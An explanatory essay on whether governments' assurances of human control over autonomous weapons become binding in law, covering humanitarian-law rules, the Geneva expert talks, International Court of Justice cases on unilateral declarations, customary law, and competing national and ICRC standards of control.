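# Whether state assurances of human control over autonomous weapons become binding commitments

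## Autonomous weapons and the law that already governs them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (use force against) targets without further human intervention. It may use artificial intelligence but need not, and armed forces already own many such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), counts among them mines, certain armed drones, the close-in guns that defend warships by shooting down incoming missiles, and the active protection systems that do the same for vehicles.

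Many governments have responded to public worry about autonomous weapons with assurances that humans will control their use or answer for it. An assurance is easy to give, but it becomes a binding commitment only when international or domestic law obliges the state to keep it, so that the state cannot lawfully drop it by changing its policy. Whether that is happening depends on what "control" can mean once a weapon picks its own targets, and on how much the law already requires of governments.

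### One engagement, from activation to impact

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds something to hit. When an air force sends one against enemy air-defence radars, people make most of the choices before launch. They give the software a target profile, a general description of what to attack, which for a radar is the pattern of its signal and perhaps its shape or heat. They also set the area the drone may search and how long it may stay there. Then a commander orders the launch and someone activates the system. After that, the attack can run to its end without further human action.

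The drone flies its circuit while the software compares sensor readings with the profile. When the match is close enough, the drone dives and the warhead explodes. An operator watching over a working data link may be able to break off the attack until the last seconds. Without the link, the drone carries on until it strikes something or a timer disables it.

So the commander knows that the drone will hit whatever resembles a radar to its sensors within a given area and period, but not which object it will hit, or exactly where and when. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, defined autonomous weapons for a UK Parliament committee as systems in which sensors determine specifically where and when force falls. Between activation and the strike, the enemy may tow the radar away, or an ambulance may park beside it. Lawyers disagree about whether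 the "attack" begins at activation or only when the sensors find a match. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because the law requires human assessments and nobody can count on making one later.

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system excludes weapons that have only other kinds of autonomy, such as a missile that steers itself or locks on to a target a person has already chosen.

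### Degrees of human involvement

The same drone could fly under four arrangements. With remote piloting, a person steers it over a radio link, watches its camera and fires. With human approval, software searches for targets, but the drone does not fire until a person authorises that particular strike. British ministers described their forces' practice in roughly these terms in a 2014 answer, reproduced in *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* by the campaign group Article 36. They said a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons, though in a very small number of cases something other than a human had found the target.

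Under human supervision, the drone attacks unless an operator stops it, so an operator who is distracted or slow has in effect approved the attack. Close-in guns on ships work this way. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapon systems now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time, but it also warns of systems that select and strike targets too fast for anyone to intervene. In unsupervised operation, nobody can intervene. A buried mine is the oldest example, and a drone out of radio range is a newer one.

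Supervised and unsupervised weapons count as autonomous weapon systems, but a drone that waits for a pilot or for approval does not. Many modern drones could switch between these modes, so diplomats in Geneva have had to decide how to class them. In September 2026 the chair of the talks told delegates that their working definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. On that reading, a drone that can attack without approval is an autonomous weapon system even if its crew normally keeps the approval step on.

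Decision-support systems are programs that propose or rank targets for a human to approve, and the strike may come from an ordinary aircraft or gun. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes them because a person still chooses to apply force to a specific target at a specific time. A government can therefore rely heavily on software to find targets and still correctly say that it has used no autonomous weapon.

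Armed forces have so far mostly used autonomous weapons within narrow limits. The ICRC reports that they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and that many of the systems are fixed in position. It also sees these limits loosening as militaries widen the range of targets and develop swarms and offensive loitering munitions.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

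International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Three of its rules matter most here.

The principle of distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. If enemy soldiers are using a common model of utility truck, a drone programmed to target that model may also strike one carrying families fleeing the fighting.

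Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. It may be lawful to destroy a radar in an empty desert but unlawful to destroy an identical one on the roof of an occupied apartment block.

The rule on precautions in attack requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a commander could just as well use a weapon whose operator can abort when a civilian bus pulls up, the rule may require choosing it over one that nobody can recall.

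All three bind people and the states or armed groups they fight for. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by government experts, states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A drone cannot break the law, and a manufacturer cannot fulfil a commander's duty by writing good software.

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon, such as the radar-hunting drone, must therefore judge in advance every strike it might make, against anything that might trigger it, across the whole area and time it is active, while someone who fires at a chosen target has only one strike to judge. The ICRC reasons that a commander can make this judgment honestly only with tight limits on targets, area and duration, and only where there are no civilians. It thinks the task is close to impossible when the targets are people, because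 a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it can look much alike to a sensor, and a fighter's legal status can change within seconds.

States accept the three rules but disagree about what follows from them. The law does not mention autonomous weapon systems by name, so any requirement of human control has to be derived from rules written for human attackers. The ICRC finds substantial requirements in those rules and wants a new treaty to spell them out. Türkiye took a much narrower view at the September 2026 session. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to human control and judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. If the ICRC is right, a government that promises human control is largely promising to obey the law. If Türkiye is right, that government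 may be promising more than the law requires, which makes the promise easier to withdraw.

States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, must also review each new weapon before fielding it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The ICRC's view is that a system should fail this review if it is so opaque that its users cannot predict or explain what it will strike, but each state reviews its own weapons.

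### The Convention and its expert group

Governments have argued over new rules mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which deals with weapons that may injure people excessively or strike indiscriminately. Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* dates the treaty to 1980. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the main text contains general provisions, including those on how states join and negotiate additions, while the prohibitions are in five protocols.

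Each protocol is a separate treaty that binds only the states that accept it. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from March 2025, lists 128 parties to the Convention, of which 111 had accepted the protocol on blinding laser weapons and 99 the one on explosive remnants of war. A state could likewise decline a protocol on autonomous weapons and remain a party to the Convention.

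The parties decide by consensus. They have assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, in which states' delegates negotiate and outside bodies such as the ICRC submit papers. Since 2024 its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, has worked through successive drafts that delegates call the rolling text, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* describes the group's task up to 2026 as formulating the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft rules for years without settling whether they would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the group agreed on a text in September 2026, and that in November the parties gave it two more years and again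 postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework.

### A British promise of 2013

One of the earliest assurances is also one of the most firmly worded. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control". His statement is in the official record of Parliament (Hansard, *Armed Forces*, 2013). On 17 June a Foreign Office minister, Alistair Burt, repeated Astor's words in the House of Commons and added that the operation of British weapons "will always be under human control as an absolute guarantee of human oversight".

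The rest of Burt's speech, in Hansard (2013), is much more guarded. He gave the guarantee "as a matter of policy". He said Britain had "no plans at present" to develop fully autonomous weapons, but he declined to turn that into a formal national moratorium, which a United Nations investigator had just asked all states to adopt. He argued that existing law was robust enough, and that Britain must "reserve the right to develop and use technology as it evolves", within international law, because nobody could foresee how the technology would develop.

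It was also unclear what he had guaranteed. Paul Flynn, an opposition MP, asked about a naval weapon that works entirely automatically once its crew has set the parameters. Burt replied that setting the parameters was the human element, and that nobody needs to press a button for each missile a ship fires in its own defence. But a few minutes earlier he had accepted a definition of autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and the ship's defences seem to fit it. Lord Astor had tried to draw the line elsewhere. In his view, an automatic system reacts to a few stimuli in the same way each time, like a car's automatic gearbox, while a fully autonomous one would make high-level decisions that its users might not be able to predict in detail. Under the Geneva experts' December 2025 draft, a weapon can still count as autonomous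 when a human sets its target parameters, which goes against Burt's answer, at least as a matter of definition.

For offensive weapons, the ministers did make a stricter promise that no planned system would be able to attack targets without involving a human in the decision. The radar-hunting drone, flying without an approval step, would presumably have broken that promise.

If a later British government wanted the drone, the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions would bind it just as they bound Burt's government, and the drone would have to pass a legal review. Article 36's *Killer Robots* says that the government had "committed in parliament" to human control. Opponents could accuse the new ministers of breaking that promise, but to accuse them of breaking the law, they would need a rule that gives a minister's words legal force. International law does bind states to some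 statements they make alone, but a policy statement whose author reserves the right to change it as the technology develops is unlikely to be one of them.

Nia Griffith, the MP who had called the June debate, wanted something harder to undo. She pointed to a recent American defence directive, to a new protocol under the Convention, and to the separate treaty by which a group of states had banned cluster munitions. With the possibilities that others have raised since, these are the main routes from assurance to obligation:

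- Unilateral declaration: a government makes a public statement of the kind to which international law holds a state, with no treaty partner needed.
- Directive: a defence ministry writes the assurance into its own orders, which its staff must follow until the ministry rewrites them.
- Statute: a legislature turns the assurance into domestic law, and ministers must obey it until the legislature repeals it.
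- Contract: a supplier sells its technology on condition that the armed forces respect certain limits on its use.
- Treaty: states accept a protocol to the Convention, or a separate agreement outside it, and can leave only on the terms that international law allows.
- Customary law: states generally act in the same way because they believe the law requires it, until the practice binds even governments that signed nothing.

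## When a government's statement binds it in law

A state can bind itself in international law through a statement alone, without a treaty or another government's acceptance. Most official statements are not binding, however. The criteria for distinguishing a binding promise from a policy announcement come largely from a dispute over nuclear tests in the Pacific.

### France's last atmospheric tests

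Between 1966 and 1972 France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere at Mururoa, a Polynesian atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. In May 1973 Australia took France to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, and asked it to declare further tests unlawful and order France to stop. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and stayed away from the hearings. It carried out two more series of tests, despite the Court's interim order to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia.

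In 1974 French officials began to say that the atmospheric tests were ending. In June the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground tests after the summer series. The French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand, which had brought a parallel case, that the coming tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last in the atmosphere. On 25 July the president dropped that qualification, telling a press conference he had made it clear that "this round of atmospheric tests would be the last". In September the foreign minister told the United Nations General Assembly that France had taken steps to test underground from the following year. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had omitted the embassy's qualifying phrase, he acknowledged it.

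The International Court of Justice (1974) held that France's public statements legally bound it to hold no more atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, although Australia's attorney-general thought the French foreign minister's words fell "far short of an undertaking".

The Court held that a state's public declaration of what it will do is a legal undertaking if the state means to be bound. Other states don't have to give anything in return, accept the declaration or reply to it, and the declaration can be spoken or written. The Court based this rule on good faith, the principle that also makes treaties binding. Other states may rely on the declaration, so they may demand that the state keep it.

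The Court then read the French statements as a whole, giving most weight to the president's because a head of state speaks for the state. France had always insisted that its tests were lawful, but this did not prevent its statements from binding it, since a state can accept a duty without admitting that it already had one. The Court also refused to read into the undertaking any "arbitrary power of reconsideration", so France could not change its mind whenever it liked.

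The judges concluded, by nine votes to six, that Australia's claim no longer had any object and left them nothing to decide, so they did not have to rule on whether atmospheric testing was illegal. *Word Made Law*, a scholarly comment on the case, describes avoiding that question as a choice and suggests that the nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them. The Court thus had a reason to find a promise in the French statements, and it would not have that reason with an ordinary policy speech.

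### Mali's frontier and Rwanda's reservations

Judges were harder to persuade in later cases. Mali and its neighbour Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, fought over their border in December 1974, and African governments set up a commission to mediate. Mali's president told a French news agency that his government would comply even if the commission decided that the frontier ran through Bamako, the capital. Burkina Faso later argued that this bound Mali to the line the mediators had sketched. Mali called the remark "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences".

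A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) found that the remark had no legal effect. The judges said that whether a declaration binds a state depends entirely on the state's intention, and that a court must be especially cautious when the declaration is not addressed to anyone in particular. They distinguished the case from that of France, which could hardly have negotiated a settlement with each of its opponents without undermining its claim that the tests were lawful, and so could commit itself only through a unilateral declaration. Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an ordinary agreement to accept the commission's findings but had not done so.

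The same reasoning weakens most assurances about autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed an instrument on the subject in Geneva for years, so a judge might well ask why a state that wanted to be bound made a speech instead of concluding a treaty. A state that had pushed for a binding protocol and failed to get one could fairly answer that it cannot conclude a treaty alone.

In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2006), the International Court of Justice considered whether a minister's statement had bound Rwanda. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was suing Rwanda, which had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation, a statement excluding the article that gives the Court jurisdiction. In 2005 Rwanda's justice minister told the United Nations Commission on Human Rights that "past reservations not yet withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn". Rwanda argued that a justice minister could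 not bind the state. The judges rejected that argument, noting that states increasingly authorize ministers to bind them in their own fields. But they found that her statement was at most a very general declaration of intent, because she was presenting general policy, named no particular reservation and gave no date.

Congo also pointed to a 1995 decree in which Rwanda's president had withdrawn every reservation. Rwanda had published the decree in its official journal but never notified the other parties to the convention, so the Court held that the withdrawal had no effect between states. This notification requirement is specific to treaty reservations, but it illustrates a wider difficulty with promises a government makes only at home.

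### The Commission's principles

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, distilled these cases into a short set of rules. Under the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), a declaration can bind the state that makes it when it meets these conditions:

- The state makes it publicly and shows that it wants to be bound.
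- The speaker has authority. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it automatically, while others may have it within their own fields.
- The terms are clear and specific. If their scope is in doubt, the narrower reading prevails.

Whether a statement is binding also depends on its context, including how other states react. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, made statements about when they would refrain from using nuclear weapons. States without such weapons doubted that the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission observed that the content of the statements proved them right. Several declarations to the same effect may together bind a state even if none would have done so alone, as may have happened with France.

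A state can still withdraw a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. The Commission would consider any terms the declaration contains about withdrawal, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. It applies treaty law's strict limits to the last of these, so a new weapon on the market would not automatically justify withdrawal.

These conditions protect governments as well as their audiences. A United Nations document from the Commission's work records the view that states should be able to make statements "without feeling constrained by the possibility of having to accept legal commitments". Ministers would presumably make fewer firm statements if each one created a legal obligation.

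A binding promise may also lack a court to enforce it. In the Rwandan case, the International Court of Justice stressed that its jurisdiction always depends on the consent of the states involved, even in a dispute about genocide.

### A defence minister's assurance to parliament

Lord Astor's 2013 promise that British weapons would "always—always—" be under human control meets some of these tests. It was public, and weapons fall within a defence minister's field. After the Rwandan case, Britain could not dismiss his words just because he was not foreign secretary. But the judges in that case had in mind ministers exercising powers in foreign relations, and Astor was answering to his own parliament. The French defence minister's words were treated as part of a whole with his president's statements.

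The promise is weaker on clarity and intention. "Always" is firm, but "human control" could mean approving each strike or only setting a weapon's parameters in advance, and the rule of narrow interpretation favours the weaker meaning. Three months later, Alistair Burt reserved a right to use technology as it evolved, which suggests that Britain did not mean to be bound. Even if a court found the promise binding, it would have to consider that reservation when deciding whether Britain could withdraw.

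A foreign secretary could make a stronger statement by telling the General Assembly that the United Kingdom undertakes, towards all states, never to use a weapon that strikes without a person approving the specific target. The office itself gives a foreign secretary authority to bind the state, the statement would be addressed to other governments, and its terms would be much less open to dispute. A later government that withdrew the undertaking simply because it had changed its mind would probably be breaking international law.

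### Two presidents on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed a "need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

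The presidents clearly had authority to speak for their states, and both governments made the point public. It is also narrower than the British promise because it covers only one kind of decision. But the presidents affirmed a need for human control without promising to maintain it. They did not say what control requires, who must exercise it or what would follow if one side automated part of its launch system. The sentence appears in a summary of a diplomatic meeting, next to a commitment to "promote AI for good for all". If the two governments had wanted an obligation, they could have signed an agreement, as Mali and Burkina Faso could have done.

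The statement could count as an agreement because both sides joined in it, but that would also depend on whether they meant to create legal duties, and two separately issued summaries are weak evidence that they did. American legislation on the subject raises a separate question of domestic law. The statement probably matters more politically than legally. Either government can cite it against the other, and a president who disowned it would have to explain why.

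The presidents' statement offers much less assurance about conventional weapons. For military AI in general, they stressed only the need to weigh the risks carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner", wording that could allow a drone to choose its own targets.

### How statements and conduct become custom

A unilateral statement can also help create law for all countries. In 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the continental shelf, the seabed off the American coast, for the United States. His proclamation alone could not bind other countries, but they responded with similar claims, and a 1958 treaty adopted its content. The International Law Commission describes the proclamation as the start of a customary process that produced a new rule very quickly.

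The Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (United Nations, 2018) set out how to identify such rules. A customary rule exists only if there is a general practice among states and they accept that practice as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, and they must look for evidence of it separately from the practice. A practice that governments follow only from habit or convenience does not create a rule, however many of them follow it.

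State practice includes what governments say as well as what they do. The United Nations conclusions give official statements before a legislature and the deployment of weapons as examples, so Astor's assurance counts as British practice even if it does not bind Britain directly. Deliberately not acting can also count. Campaign groups and the ICRC can influence what states do, but their statements are not state practice. Where a government's words and conduct conflict, its practice as a whole may carry less weight.

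Practice across all states must be widespread, representative and close to uniform. Some time has to pass, but there is no minimum period. The states most involved in an activity matter especially, as coastal states do for a rule about navigation. For autonomous weapons, these would presumably include the countries that make and use them, and perhaps the countries where others use them. The Commission warns against reserving this category for powerful states.

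The best evidence that a government accepts a rule as law is an express public statement that the law requires, permits or forbids something. Military manuals, government legal opinions and positions on international resolutions can also be evidence. A resolution cannot create customary law by itself, and the statements governments make when they vote or join a consensus may show that they do not accept its content as law.

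A state is not bound by a new customary rule if it is a persistent objector. To qualify, it must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make its objection known to other states and maintain it without significant contradiction. A state that abandons its objection becomes bound by the rule. Persistent objection does not exempt a state from a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which international law allows no departure. If enough states object to a customary rule while it is forming, they can prevent it from forming.

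### Türkiye's statement of September 2026

Türkiye's statement to the expert group was meant to avoid creating an obligation. Its delegate spoke just before the group was due to adopt its report, which contained a passage on human judgement and control. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said Türkiye would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. The delegate added that the references to human control set no new standard and that "must" reflected only duties each state already had. Türkiye also said that it was not a party to Additional Protocol I and that accepting the wording did not mean acknowledging it as settled custom. It asked for the statement to appear in the meeting's record and on the Convention's website.

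The statement makes it very hard to cite Türkiye's support for the report as evidence that Türkiye accepts a legal duty of human control, though it cannot change the report or limit what other states accept. It could also help Türkiye claim persistent-objector status later, since the delegate spoke openly to other governments, apparently before any new rule had formed. To keep that protection, Türkiye would have to repeat the objection when circumstances called for it and avoid contradicting it.

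An opponent could still argue that Türkiye did not object clearly enough. The Commission requires an unambiguous refusal to be bound by a particular emerging rule, and Türkiye explained how it read a text, which is not quite the same. The fact that no delegation replied before the chair suspended the meeting does not show that others agreed, because silence counts as acceptance only if a reaction was called for, and Türkiye was mainly describing its own position.

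### Whether repeated assurances are already custom

There is a respectable argument that human control is already a customary rule. Governments have promised it since at least 2013, their promises count as practice, and thirteen years may be long enough to establish a custom. States comply with a prohibition mainly by refraining from the prohibited conduct, so advocates do not need dramatic examples of compliance. Even an apparent breach can support their case. The United Nations conclusions cite a ruling that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule. Burt defended automatic naval weapons as being under human control, and did not claim a right to abandon it.

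The argument for a customary rule is weakest on acceptance as law. A government that describes its assurance as policy, or reserves the right to revise it, suggests that it feels legally free to act otherwise. Practice on that basis does not create customary law, and a statement that no legal rule exists can cancel the effect of conduct that would otherwise support one. Türkiye's disclaimer is explicit on this point.

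Armed forces also field weapons that strike without anyone approving each target. How much this weakens the argument that human control is customary law depends on what human control requires. If a person must approve every strike, these weapons contradict the rule, and some of the states whose practice matters most have them. If people must only choose the target profile and set limits before activation, much of the existing practice fits, but the rule adds little to what commanders must already do to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Governments have repeated the same words without agreeing on one rule, so the stricter version is not yet custom.

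Advocates have a stronger case if they argue from the old rules instead of the recent promises. The Commission allows lawyers, with caution, to deduce a specific duty from a more general customary one. The ICRC's reasoning could support such a deduction. If the law of attack already requires human judgement, a duty of control exists whether or not any minister has promised it. Türkiye could not avoid that duty as a persistent objector, because its objection would have come after the rule had formed. It would have to argue that the old rules never required such control.

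## How governments define human control

Campaigners, governments and the ICRC have each proposed standards for human control of weapons, and some of these standards would permit weapons that others would ban.

### Article 36 and the British promise

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013, a few weeks after Lord Astor promised that British weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots*, Article 36 welcomed his promise but compared it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data without human approval, and this would be "entirely legal" if someone could show that the system properly assessed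 the principles of the law of war.

The ministry's doctrine therefore left room for attacks that its minister seemed to have ruled out. Article 36 wanted to know what he meant by "control". Someone sets the parameters of even the most autonomous weapon, so if that is enough, the promise excludes nothing. The group asked Britain to commit itself to meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least these requirements:

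- Information: the operator and planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects there, and the reason why any particular object has come up as a target.
- Action: a human operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for what happens.

The words "over individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". The group Article 36 accepted that one attack may involve several objects, such as the vehicles in a convoy. But it thought control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. It conceded that existing law did not expressly require such control, and it wanted a treaty that would.

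Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) brought the phrase "meaningful human control" to Geneva that November, as a question about the point at which control stops being meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a later briefing for delegates, derived the idea from two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. A weapon that waits for human approval can therefore still fail the standard.

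### Judgment in place of control in American policy

The United States avoids promising "control". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), written for the Geneva experts, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. The Phalanx gun on warships, for example, hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. American officials expected such cases to multiply as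 the technology improved. The standard could therefore permit increasing autonomy without any change to its wording.

The officials had a serious argument for separating judgment from control. An operator may control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment if he reflexively approves the strikes it recommends. Automation can improve judgment by freeing an operator from basic tasks, and it can carry out human intentions better than a human would. The officials cited an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when the pilot is about to fly into the ground and returns control once the danger has passed.

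The reflexive operator is essentially the button-presser whom Roff and Moyes described. They wanted a more substantial kind of control, while the American officials concluded that control is only a means of ensuring that force carries out the intentions of commanders and operators.

In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States confirmed that it does not use terms like "meaningful human control" in its own policies. With six allies, including Britain, Japan and Australia, it had proposed instead that combatants who rely on a weapon to find or attack targets must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the weapon is expected to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. A commander could therefore lawfully have very little control over a weapon if trusting it was reasonable.

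The American standard imposes some limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for further human input. The officials wrote that even a strike on the authorised target could count as unintended if the two sides agree a ceasefire after the commander has authorised the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also highlights the requirement that trained operators can readily understand the weapon's interface. But the directive sets no maximum time, area or number of strikes, so it allows a long search over a wide area if the commander intends one.

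The definitions may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued in *Defining Autonomy* that the new version should cover the software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones. They said the existing definition, "select and engage targets", already describes what such software will soon do.

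### China's five conditions

China has endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons since at least 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would affect very few. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online essay, China's 2018 definition had five features. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) keeps them, with small changes, as the marks of an "unacceptable" system:

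- Lethality: the weapon carries a payload sufficient to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of the task.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

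China suggested a treaty against weapons that meet all five conditions, modelled on the Convention's protocol on blinding lasers. Because a weapon would have to meet every condition to be banned, each one narrows the ban. It would not cover a weapon that hunts people unsupervised and cannot be recalled if its software stayed fixed, or a self-learning weapon that someone could switch off. Commanders would have little use for a weapon that met every condition, since it might attack their own troops, and international humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China presented the list as open to additions and asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, but as it stands the proposal would ban almost nothing that an armed force wants.

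China's description of "acceptable" weapons is more demanding. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". Read literally, this is stricter than the American directive, which does not require every autonomous weapon to have a supervisor who can stop it. However, China would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so the stricter language would not create a common obligation.

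### Fully and partly autonomous weapons

France and Germany also divide autonomous weapons into a group to ban and a group to regulate. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a survey by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), covers a 2022 working paper they wrote with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The seven governments would outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate other weapons with autonomous functions to make sure armed forces use them lawfully.

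France roughly defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that could set its own objectives or change its mission without human approval. A drone that picks its own targets counts as only partly autonomous if a commander has set the type of target, the area and the time. A French or German minister could therefore promise never to use fully autonomous weapons and still buy a radar-hunting drone, though most listeners would probably take the promise to exclude it.

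Under this split, the regulations for partly autonomous weapons matter most, and their effect depends on which weapons the rules cover. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* quotes France as wanting a description that would "remain wide reaching". Several delegations pointed out that covering a weapon does not mean banning it. China, India, Israel, Russia, the United States and others insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which delegates have argued over for a decade. A state could later use that word to argue that the rules do not apply to a weapon aimed at equipment, even if the blast would kill the people operating it.

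Russia has accepted in the Geneva talks that humans should keep control of autonomous weapons, but argued that each state should choose the forms and methods, which would let each government decide what its own promise means. Israel told the United Nations in 2024 that such weapons may serve humanitarian considerations as well as military necessity, an argument against treating less human involvement as a harm in itself. Russia, Israel and India want the word "lethal" in the text, but the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* listed all three among the countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided in 2024.

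### The parts of control

An officer could not learn from any of these formulas how long a drone may search. A more precise rule would have to break control into parts and set limits on some of them.

The type of target is probably the simplest part to regulate, because people choose the target profile before launch. A rule could allow profiles of missiles and radars and forbid profiles of people.

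Limits on area and duration keep a commander's knowledge from going out of date. A smaller area contains fewer things that might trigger the weapon, and a shorter search leaves less time for civilians to arrive. Article 36 noted that the case for existing anti-missile guns and shells that use sensors to find vehicles rests on operators understanding the sensors and controlling where or for how long they work. The American officials gave an example in which the limit on area provides nearly all the control. If a weapon can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, which is itself a lawful target, using it is much like shelling the complex with artillery.

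A rule could also cap the number of attacks, so that the weapon has to wait for a human to look again after one strike, or after a few against the same group of targets. This cap would come closest to Article 36's idea of control over individual attacks. It would also stop a commander from starting a day of separate strikes with one activation order.

A weapon is predictable if its users can know in advance what will trigger it and what it will then do, which is much harder if it goes on learning after testing. Understanding depends on the user, and even a predictable weapon can surprise a badly trained crew. The American officials cited studies of accidents in which Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft. They concluded that failures often come from operator error, and that better training could prevent some of them.

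A rule requiring that operators be able to stop a weapon would have to specify by what point they must be able to do so. The US directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a weapon that operators could stop only after its missile had hit would not qualify.

These parts can partly make up for one another. If jamming may cut the link, a commander can shorten the search. Similarly, a long patrol over empty sea may be safer than five minutes over a market town. This is the best argument for flexible standards such as "appropriate" or "context-appropriate". But if every part is adjustable, a government can always claim that strength in one made up for weakness in another.

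Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) separated two problems that such a list can blur. One is the quality of human involvement, which training and good design can improve. The other, which they considered more important, is which decisions only a human may take. A government could meet high standards for training, testing and interfaces and still let the weapon take every decision after launch.

### The Red Cross's proposed limits

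The ICRC would fix the type of target and let most of the other parts vary with the circumstances. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the draft then before the experts as a basis for treaty negotiations but asked for two additions.

The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any whose target profile represents people. Besides the danger to civilians and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary.

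The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then carries civilians again. By the time a drone finds it, the bus may be protected again, while a tank is very unlikely to have become a civilian object.

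The ICRC also wanted to keep the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. That ban gives a reason to limit how long a weapon operates and over how large an area, though it sets no numerical limit on either.

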